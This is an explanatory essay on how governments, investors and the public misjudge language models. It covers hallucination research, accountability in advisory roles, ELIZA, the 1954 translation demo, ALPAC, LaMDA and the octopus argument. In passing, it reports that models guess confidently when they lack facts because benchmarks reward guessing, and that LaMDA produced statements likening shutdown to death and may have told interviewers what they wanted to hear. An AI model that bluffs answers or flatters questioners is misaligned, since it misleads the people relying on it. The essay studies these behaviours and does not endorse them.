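# How governments, investors and the public misread what language models can do, and what would justify trusting them in human roles

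## Language models, social roles and misreading

A language model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to answer questions and act as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. By the start of 2026, almost a billion people used such general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Some of those people ask the models questions they would otherwise take to a lawyer, a doctor or a clerk at a public office, and some companies and governments now use models in such roles.

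A misreading is a belief about what a model can do that the evidence does not support, whether it overestimates or underestimates the model. Language models are hard to judge because they write well. A person who can explain a rule clearly has usually learned it, so a clear explanation is fair evidence of knowledge. It is weaker evidence when it comes from a language model, because of how developers make the model.

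### How a language model produces text

Developers begin by collecting text from web pages, books, news articles and program code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. During pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

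To predict the next word well, a language model has to learn facts as well as grammar. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), a tutorial for newcomers, compares two unfinished sentences. The first stops after "The dog ate the", and knowing English is enough to continue it with a noun or something that leads up to one. The second stops just before the year in which Congress signed the Declaration of Independence. "1501" would be as grammatical there as "1776", and only knowledge of history favours the right date. Nearly every sentence in the training text gives the model practice in grammar, but a particular fact may appear once or never.

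Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers train it on sample instructions with good replies, and then on people's judgements of its outputs, to make the kinds of answer people prefer more probable. In mathematics and programming, where software can check results, developers can reward correct ones directly. Many newer models also generate intermediate steps before the final answer, which has helped most in mathematics, coding and science. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding politeness to an otherwise unchanged model.

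When a user types a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one, often with some randomness, and the process repeats with that token added. Because of the randomness, the same question can produce different answers. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The product built around the model may add standing instructions, a web search, a store of documents or filters, and these additions can matter a great deal. Lin cites a genomics test on which an older model with access to public gene databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. People who say that a model "only predicts the next word" describe the mechanism accurately, but their description is a poor guide to what the whole system can do.

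### Why fluent text can be false

An adviser to shop owners tells them what the law requires. Suppose an owner asks how much notice she must give an employee before changing a shift, and the rule is in a city ordinance that few websites discuss. A language model in the adviser's role can easily write a sentence like "employers must give at least so many days' notice", because its training text will have contained many of them. But it may get the number of days wrong, because little of that text probably covered this ordinance.

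Researchers call plausible falsehoods of this sort hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical account of where they come from. They compare writing true statements with an easier job, sorting a half-and-half mixture of true and false statements. Any language model can do the sorting: one simply counts a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that rarely generated falsehoods would therefore also sort well, and a model that sorts badly must generate falsehoods. Roughly,

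error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × error rate of sorting,

minus two corrections. These are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and when the model's probabilities agree, overall, with the training text. If the facts follow no pattern and the training text lacks them, sorting is no better than tossing a coin. Half the statements then land in the wrong pile, and the bound climbs towards 1.

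Birthdays are the standard example, because nothing else about a person predicts the date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of them, even if every sentence in the training text is true. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Laws follow more of a pattern than birthdays do, but a notice period of ten days still looks as lawful as one of fourteen.

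None of this forces an assistant to guess. A model that always produced "I don't know" would make no errors, and post-training could in principle teach a model to decline when it lacks the fact. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none, so developers who tune a model to such tests also train it to guess. Human raters add to this pressure because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and post-training teaches the model to match that preference.

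How far this problem can be fixed is in dispute. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. It also cites evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of how likely their answers are to be right. Both can be true, because the proof covers all conceivable questions and the shop owner needs a warning only about hers. She cannot yet count on getting one. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed 59% of the time when it lacked the answer to a factual question. Yet the same model ranked second for factual accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Someone who reads a single answer cannot easily tell whether it is a guess.

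### What a social role consists of

A social role is a position, such as doctor, lawyer or official, that carries tasks, duties to particular people, and answerability when things go wrong. The adviser's tasks are to find the current rule, check that it covers this shop, and explain it. The adviser has a duty to the shop owner to keep her affairs confidential, to ask about anything she left out, such as how many people she employs, and to admit when they don't know enough to answer. Answerability means that if the advice is wrong and the city fines her, she can complain to someone who must explain what happened and who may have to compensate her or lose the post.

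An exam covers some of the tasks involved in advising on employment law, but candidates have no client, and a wrong answer does not result in a fine.

A model cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, but that alone does not rule it out of a role, because the organisation that deploys it can answer for its errors. Courts can also require the organisation to do so. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin discusses, a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. The same model may therefore be fit for a role in one arrangement and unfit in another. A city office that offers the model's advice under its own name, checks it and puts right any errors takes on the responsibility that the model cannot. If the shop owner asks a general chatbot the same question at home, it is much less clear who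 has taken on any duty towards her.

### From a fluent answer to a role

Between reading one good answer and relying on the model as she would on an adviser, the shop owner passes through a chain of inference:

- The answer is fluent. It is clear and grammatical, and it sounds like a lawyer.
- So the model understands the question and the law.
- So it is competent at the task, and will get other questions of this kind right.
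- So it is fit for the role of adviser.

One objection to inferring understanding from fluency is that a false notice period reads just as well as a true one. The inference also depends on what "understanding" means. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from human understanding, which comes with a body and experience. On that account, current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains but lack the human kind. Functional understanding is what matters for the shop owner's purposes.

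Even so, a system that understands language well in one task may not be competent at the next. Serrano and colleagues give the example of software that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable. "Runs for a long time" is praise for a battery-operated toothbrush but doubtful praise for a film, so a system that does well on film reviews may do badly on toothbrush reviews. Today's models are far more general, but they remain uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, calls their capabilities "jagged". Leading systems answered expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Developers have since closed some gaps of this kind. People who can manage hard questions can generally manage easy ones, but the shop owner cannot use her experience of people to predict where the models' remaining gaps are.

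However good a language model's answers are, they do not show that it is fit for a human role if nobody has taken on the role's duties and accountability for them.

The chain describes how people tend to reason, but competence does not logically depend on understanding. If an audit found that a model gave the right notice period in 999 cases out of 1,000, the shop owner would have good evidence of its competence at that task, whether or not it understood the question. A sceptic who is sure that models understand nothing may conclude that they can do nothing useful, but that conclusion also needs its own evidence.

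Officials, investors and the public probably start at different points in the inference from fluency to competence to fitness for a role. Members of the public meet a model in conversation, so they tend to start from its fluent answers, often with little other evidence. Investors tend to start from competence, because they hear about models from the companies that sell them, which talk about work done and money saved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, includes the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards", which describes the quality of the work but not who is responsible for it. Officials tend to start from fitness for the role, because they decide whether a model may advise citizens or stand in for someone who does. These differences are inferred from how each group encounters the technology, and nobody appears to have measured them. The groups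 also overlap, since an official who buys a system may well have chatted to a similar one at home.

### Anthropomorphism and "computers are social actors"

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as understanding or feeling, to something that is not human. It helps explain why people hardly notice that they are inferring understanding from fluency. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review several explanations of the habit. One is that people evolved to detect minds too readily, because mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal. Language is an especially strong cue, because until recently only people could sustain a varied conversation. Descartes considered the ability to use words appropriately in different circumstances the only reliable outward sign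 of thought.

Freire and colleagues propose the name "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind human-sounding text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They suggest that the impression may persist even when people know they are dealing with a program. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot, credited it with understanding. The review article that proposes the term does not measure how strong the impression is, and the term does not imply that people are always wrong to attribute mental qualities to a model.

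The best-known experimental evidence is older than today's language models. In a study published in 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues tested whether people are polite to computers. Students took a short lesson and a test on a desktop computer, which then praised its own teaching. Some rated its performance on that same computer and others on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, much as people are kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face. This and later work led to the theory that "computers are social actors", which holds that people automatically follow social rules with machines even when they know those rules don't apply.

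The original comparison had ten people in each group. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated it with 132 participants and found no difference, with both groups scoring 5.7. Heyselaar's explanation is that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as people become familiar with it. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants now assume all computers share their data, and so were polite on both machines. Both scores are close to the "polite" score of 1994, which is consistent with this second explanation.

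It is unsettled whether the effect holds for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that it does, because chatbots are still new and offer richer social cues than a desktop computer, but this is the study's starting assumption, not a result. By contrast, *One size fits all* found that people treated robots less considerately than they treat other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to robots. In any case, politeness is weak evidence of misreading, because a shop owner can thank a chatbot and still look up the ordinance.

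### Errors in both directions

People misread language models by underrating them as well as by overrating them. Lin describes both errors. Some people see a striking demonstration and assume the model is consistently competent, while others take the training method as proof that nothing of substance is going on. Underclaiming, or describing a system as less able than it is, also does harm. The shop owner who trusts a notice period that a model invented may pay a fine, but if she dismisses a reliable service, she may go without advice she could not otherwise afford.

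Beliefs about models also go out of date quickly. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified all 17 million lines with several checking programs. Models also do routine office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists filling in online forms and updating customer records alongside a 98% score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

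Excellence of this kind does not show that a model would be a good adviser. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's verdict on one model, but the weakness would matter more to the shop owner than to a mathematician, who can state the problem exactly and have a program check the result.

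## Historical cases: machine translation, ELIZA and LaMDA

People inferred competence from fluent output decades before large language models existed. Two early examples are a machine translation demonstration in 1954 and the chatbot ELIZA, described in 1966. Both programs were small enough to follow step by step, so one can compare what people believed about them with what the programs did. In 2022, a Google engineer concluded that a modern language model, LaMDA, had feelings.

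### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration of 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences onto punched cards, and a computer printed them in English almost at once. IBM had built the system with Georgetown University, where Léon Dostert ran the language institute. The New York Times reported the demonstration on its front page the next day. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954) described it as apparently the first success of its kind.

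The Georgetown-IBM system had a dictionary of 250 entries, counting word stems and endings separately, and six grammar rules. Hutchins (2004) reconstructs how they worked in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. Each Russian entry had at most two English equivalents, and code numbers determined which neighbouring entry the computer checked before choosing between them or changing the word order. For example, the stem "ugl-" could become "coal" or "angle", so the computer checked the ending that followed. The ending "-a" carried the code for the second equivalent, so the computer printed "angle". With the ending "-ya", it printed "coal".

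Georgetown's linguists also chose the sentences. There were more than 60, mostly about organic chemistry and built on a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes" and "Iron is obtained out of ore". None was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. About 20 covered other subjects, and reporters preferred to quote these, including "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". Hutchins judges that the system could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns if the team had enlarged the dictionary. But the team had written entries and codes for the general sentences specially for the demonstration, so the sentences that most impressed reporters were the weakest evidence of a general ability to translate.

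Members of the Georgetown group later denied that they had rigged the demonstration, and the program did generate its translations by rule. The press was also open about how small it was, and Plumb mentioned the 250-word vocabulary near the top of his article. People were wrong about what would follow. Plumb saw no foreseeable limit to the vocabulary, and IBM's Cuthbert Hurd pointed out that the computer could store about a million short words, more than the number of entries in Webster's dictionary. That made translation look like a storage problem. Plumb also wrote that the instructions picked whichever meaning "best fits the context". This describes the "ugl-" rule fairly, but few readers would have guessed that the context was a single word ending. Dostert, who wanted to attract research funds, forecast that machines might be translating in important fields within five years, or perhaps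 three.

Government sponsors moved more slowly than the newspapers. Georgetown received no official support until June 1956, when the National Science Foundation made a grant with money from the CIA. By then Soviet researchers, who had read about the demonstration, had built a prototype, and American officials seemed to be responding to that. Within months the Georgetown team gave up the 1954 method. Hutchins nevertheless thinks that sponsors later funded the field too generously and asked too few questions. Rival research groups had dismissed the demonstration from the start.

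### ALPAC and the funding cuts

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the three agencies funding the research: the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and that none was in immediate prospect. The committee used "machine translation" to mean useful text that no human had edited. It printed samples from four current systems beside the 1954 sentences and noted that the older ones were easier to read. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

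ALPAC also had results from a test with physics texts. People who read unedited machine output were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Editing improved the output but removed the saving. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation and $33 for outside translators. There was also no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

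According to Hutchins (1996), the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years. Nelson (1967) found only a handful of American institutions still working on it. But the report was only one cause of the decline. Georgetown had received no money after 1963, and projects at Harvard, Michigan and the University of Washington had also finished before the report appeared.

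Whether the cuts were a misreading depends on how one interprets ALPAC's conclusions. The evidence was strong on the committee's own question of how the US government should get Russian documents into English, and Hutchins agrees that the poor quality of the machine translations did not justify the spending. But ALPAC recommended continued support for computational linguistics as a science and for tools to help human translators, and did not ask for all research to stop. Its chairman, John Pierce, suggested spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics.

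Hutchins criticises ALPAC for comparing the 1954 program, which handled only sentences its makers had prepared for it, with later systems that translated ordinary, unprepared text. Two of those later systems were still experimental. The committee also considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies, and ignored commerce and other languages. In places it gave more weight to negative evidence. Of 22 translators who tried editing machine output, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, six about the same and eight easier, but the main report quoted at length a translator who had found it a waste of time.

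Despite these faults, an agency that needed Russian papers translated in 1966 had good reason to follow ALPAC's advice and hire people. Afterwards, the public and many scientists underestimated machine translation, taking "no immediate prospect" to mean that it was hopeless. ALPAC had conceded that a sudden advance was possible, though very unlikely. Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT and agreed that unedited output was useless, told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day. Machine translation is now an everyday tool, but it relies on methods and computers that nobody had in 1966, so its success does not prove that another decade of the old funding would have paid off.

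### ELIZA

In the same year as the ALPAC report, MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that appeared to hold a conversation. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained fully how the program worked, hoping that readers would then stop finding it magical. The program looked for keywords in what the user typed and applied a template to the sentence. The keywords and templates came from a separate list called a script. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's statements as questions.

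In the sample conversation a woman types "You don't argue with me", and the program handles the sentence in four steps:

1. It finds the keyword "you".
2. It swaps first and second person, which gives "I don't argue with you".
3. It matches this against a template that requires "I", then any words at all, then "you". The words in between are "don't argue with".
4. It puts those words into a stock frame, "Why do you think I … you", and prints "WHY DO YOU THINK I DON'T ARGUE WITH YOU".

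The program does not use the meaning of "argue" and would have handled any other verb the same way. The most impressive reply in the conversation required only one more technique. When the woman typed only "Bullies", the program found no keyword, so it retrieved a sentence it had stored earlier and asked whether this had anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come there. To a reader, the therapist seems to have noticed a connection.

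Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can seem to know nothing without losing credibility. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose. ELIZA's users likewise made sense of its replies themselves and credited the program with understanding. Weizenbaum's stricter test of understanding was whether the listener could draw valid conclusions from what it had been told. ELIZA could not, because it discarded nearly everything the user typed. He admitted that one of the program's main aims had been to conceal its lack of understanding, and thought a useful successor would have to reveal it.

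Recent archival work supports Weizenbaum's description of the program. The original code had been missing for about 50 years when Jeff Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers in 2021. Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running on an emulator of the original computer, as described in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025). The code was an earlier version than the published one, but with the 1966 script it reproduced the famous conversation except in two places, where it lacked a function that Weizenbaum added later. The mechanism could therefore produce those replies. It is less clear how typical they were, because the archive also contains many unpublished conversations, a good number of them with edits in Weizenbaum's hand.

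#### Automated therapy

Some psychiatrists saw a use for such programs. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist whom Weizenbaum knew, was developing his own program to treat patients, described in *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966). A passage from the journal that carried the paper, quoted by the digital mental health network eMHIC, suggests that a computer system could handle "several hundred patients an hour". It describes human therapists helping to design and run the system, and does not propose replacing them. The following year, Colby argued that mental hospitals already dehumanised patients by herding them together in thousands, and that computers might make their care more humane.

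Weizenbaum replied in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had assumed that a therapist must share in a patient's experience of a problem to help with it, and he was dismayed that psychiatrists could welcome a technique that left this out. He argued that people ought not to hand certain tasks to computers even if computers can do them, including roles that call for respect, understanding and love between people. He said much the same about judges. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had asked what judges know that one could not tell a computer, and Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question.

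Colby compared computer therapy with the poor care that many patients were getting, while Weizenbaum compared it with what he believed therapy had to be. Nobody had tested ELIZA in a clinic, so it offered no evidence on whether patients would get better. Researchers have since run trials of modern therapy chatbots, but even a good result would not answer Weizenbaum's moral objection.

#### How strong is the evidence for the ELIZA effect?

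The ELIZA effect is the claimed tendency to credit a simple conversational program with understanding. Much of the evidence for it is anecdotal. In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but did not say how many or what they had been told beforehand.

The best-known story about ELIZA is that Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. In another version, from an essay by Richard Wallace reproduced by Seton Hill University, she was outraged to learn that he could read the logs. In his book, Weizenbaum describes these as separate incidents and does not identify the secretary as the person who protested about the logs. Neither version proves that she thought ELIZA understood her, since she may simply have wanted to keep what she typed private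 from her employer.

In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, not as a chatbot. The evidence includes the title of Weizenbaum's 1966 paper and a signed outline for another, which begins with people who feel understood when the listener has grasped only a fragment of what they said. Weizenbaum never ran the experiments he sketched. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA in the 1960s, mainly to study conversation between two parties. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel was interested in how users made sense of the replies, but never published the work. The ELIZA effect became famous without the studies that might have shown how strong it was and who was most affected.

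### LaMDA and Blake Lemoine

In 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation. That autumn Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing it for hateful or discriminatory language. Some of its replies were about its own rights and personhood, and he came to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it had experiences and feelings. In April 2022 he sent a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?" to executives, who rejected his claim. Google then put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality. In June, Nitasha Tiku reported the story in the Washington Post, and Lemoine published a transcript of his conversations with LaMDA.

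In the transcript, LaMDA produces statements that it is a person and that being switched off would be like death. Lemoine and a colleague assembled the transcript from several sessions, though it reads as one continuous interview. Business Insider reported that the internal version drew on nine conversations over two days and that the two had rearranged some of the exchanges. Lemoine marked the questions he had reworded and said that he had left LaMDA's answers alone. But readers cannot see the original wording of those questions, and a language model's answers depend heavily on how questions are worded.

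In one question, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if this was true. LaMDA answered yes. When Tiku asked if it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered no and called itself an "AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine said that Tiku had treated it like a robot and it had told her what she wanted to hear. If so, its answers to him may also have been what he wanted to hear. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), cites a similar check on another model, GPT-3. Reed Berkowitz asked it Lemoine's question with "not" inserted before "sentient", and GPT-3 answered yes to that as well.

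Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed the claim and found no evidence for it and "lots of evidence against it". He added that such systems can talk about any fantastical subject, including what it is like to be an ice cream dinosaur. This is a good reason to distrust the transcript, but it does not show that LaMDA lacked feelings, and Gabriel did not give the evidence against the claim in his statement. The linguist Emily Bender said that people had not yet learned to stop imagining a mind behind machine-made text. Chalmers also thought Lemoine's evidence was weak, but he put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at a low but not negligible level, somewhere under 10 per cent.

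Google fired Lemoine in July 2022 and called his claims "wholly unfounded". Its first public chatbot, Bard, ran on a version of LaMDA when it launched in March 2023. Lemoine worked on such systems for a living, but by his own account he reached his conclusion as a priest rather than as a scientist, and looked for experiments to support it afterwards.

### From cases to frequencies

Records like these are useful for tracing how a misreading develops. They show who selected the sentences, what the script left the user to fill in, which questions an interviewer reworded, and how a cautious finding about the near future became a belief that something was impossible. They are a poor guide to how common misreading is, because people remember these episodes for being dramatic. Nobody counted the newspaper readers who were unimpressed by the translation machine, or the visitors to MIT who tried ELIZA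 and were bored. A rough comparison is possible for LaMDA, because Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to the model and that it knew of nobody else who had made claims like Lemoine's. His public conclusion was therefore rare among Google's staff, though some colleagues may have had similar thoughts and kept quiet. This is little evidence of what the wider public thinks about AI sentience, which researchers have since measured in surveys.

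## Arguments about fluency and understanding

Two years before she commented on LaMDA, the linguist Emily Bender co-wrote *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). The paper (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues on theoretical grounds that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it is given. If they are right, a fluent answer about notice periods is no sign that the model understood the shop owner's question.

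### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between a form and the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to get across. The relation is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that it can evoke. Understanding means recovering i from e. To do this, a listener needs to know about the situation and the speaker as well as the language. For example, this knowledge lets people work out that a photographer who asks for "a Napoleon" wants the sitter to put a hand inside the coat.

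"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus that knows no English, but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, taps the cable. Once it can predict B's replies, it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. A notices nothing while they make small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B often answered similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, and the octopus has nothing useful to send.

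The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning links words to something outside language.
2. A language model learns from form alone.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover the link.
4. So a language model does not learn meaning, and its replies make sense only because the reader makes sense of them.

The octopus story is a good reason to disregard fluency, but people sometimes take more from it than it supports, because it also implies that some other outputs would be evidence of understanding. An output is evidence of understanding if a system that understands is more likely to produce it than one that does not. The octopus makes small talk as well as B would, so small talk is not evidence of understanding. Useful comments on the catapult would be evidence, because in the story the octopus could hardly ever produce them.

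Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give relevant advice. A defender of the argument can reply that advice about bears is common in the training text, or that the task does not require understanding after all. Bender and Koller raised a possibility like the second for machine translation. They wrote that if systems that had never seen a translated sentence came to translate as well as those that had, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone can say the same about each new task a model masters, so the argument is hard to test by measuring what models can do.

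### Replies to the octopus argument

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the premise that meaning has to link words to things. "Justice" has no object to point to, and people understand "perpetual motion machine" although none can exist. Even "postage stamp" does not depend on a particular kind of object, since a stamp could be made of glass or be bigger than a house. Roughly, something is a stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in how its concept relates to other concepts. Text holds many clues to those relations, because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a model recovered key parts of how colours relate to one another from text alone.

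They grant that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", since it could not pick one out, but deny that it lacks all of it. How much the missing part matters depends on the subject. Without it, the octopus cannot help anyone build a catapult. "Notice period" is more like "postage stamp", because its meaning consists mostly of relations to employers, shifts, ordinances and fines, and a person could learn most of these from reading. The octopus is therefore a poor analogy for how an adviser on employment law understands such terms. The analogy fits better when the adviser needs facts about this particular shop, because the training text does not contain them.

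In 2020, Bender and Koller used the term "language model" only for systems trained purely to predict text, so their premise that a language model learns from form alone was true by definition. They exempted systems that also learn from photographs, from test questions with marked answers, or from dialogues with a record of whether the exchange succeeded. Today's assistants go through post-training on people's judgements of their replies, and many also learn from images. The original argument therefore applies to a base model that has seen only text, but does not obviously apply to the assistant that developers build from it. How much the post-training adds is open to question, because a good rating shows that somebody liked a reply but gives little information about what its words refer to.

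Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but think that a model's words can get their reference from the people who used them before. Suppose some ants happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a student called Luke texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano (the proof was Kurt Gödel's), even though he read the name only once and the only thing he believes about Peano is wrong. His word refers to Peano because he took it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. In the same way, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still mean elms by "elm". The words in a model's training text have such histories too. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer, and they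 leave open whether a model belongs to the community and whether it would need at least a minimal intention to use words as the community does.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model would need certain intentions for its words to mean anything, and that it cannot have them. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person is not using the name to refer to the emperor, so picking up a word from others is not enough to mean what they mean by it. Intentions also settle what ambiguous sentences mean. If Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying kind of bat and says "A bat is stuck in the window", most people would judge that she has said something false if it turns out to be a cricket bat.

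One reason they give for denying models such intentions is that software turns text into numbered tokens, and "bat" receives the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. This argument is weak because it holds only for the vector with which a token enters the network. Later layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different vectors in sentences about caves and about cricket. It is harder to say whether any such internal state amounts to an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that it does not, because training aims only at predicting tokens. Piantadosi and Hill reply that one cannot tell what a system means from its training objective and has to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

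The dispute matters less to the shop owner than its wording suggests, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from text they consider strictly meaningless.

### Stochastic parrots

The best-known phrase in this debate, "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They use it to describe a language model, which they say is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without any reference to meaning. They argue that its text seems coherent because of how people interpret language. People in conversation constantly estimate what the other person believes, intends and already knows. They do this with a stranger's writing too, building up a partial picture of the author, even when the author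 is a program.

This argument makes one claim about readers and another about models, and each rests on different evidence. ELIZA's users found a purpose in replies that had none, which illustrates the claim about readers well. For the claim about models, Bender, Gebru and colleagues relied on Bender and Koller's argument and on experiments with systems such as BERT, a Google model from 2018. BERT had scored surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When researchers added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that particular words no longer gave the answer away, its score fell to chance. That is good evidence about BERT but weak evidence about the models of 2026. Readers' tendency to find coherence where there is none also does not show that a particular text lacks it.

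Bender, Gebru and colleagues also described a danger that does not depend on what models understand. Readers assume that fluent text was written by someone accountable for it, which may not be true. Fluency can also hide mistakes. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. Anyone who could not read the Arabic had little reason to suspect an error.

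### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) makes it easier to state what fluency shows by distinguishing two kinds of competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world, which draws on reasoning, knowledge and social sense.

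"The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" needs only formal competence, because the speaker just has to make the verb agree with "dogs" rather than the closer noun, "bedroom". "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" needs both formal and functional competence. The speaker has to get the grammar right, know that bars have a minimum age and work out that 15 is below it. "You're 35, you can't go to a bar" is just as grammatical, so formal competence alone isn't enough to choose between the two. A model that gives the wrong notice period in a grammatical sentence makes the same kind of mistake.

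Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. In scanning studies, a network of areas responds when people read or listen to sentences but not when they do arithmetic, follow a computer program or think about other people's mental states. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Being good at language therefore doesn't imply being good at thinking. Mahowald and colleagues warn equally against underclaiming, as when a critic infers that a model which reasons badly must have a poor command of language.

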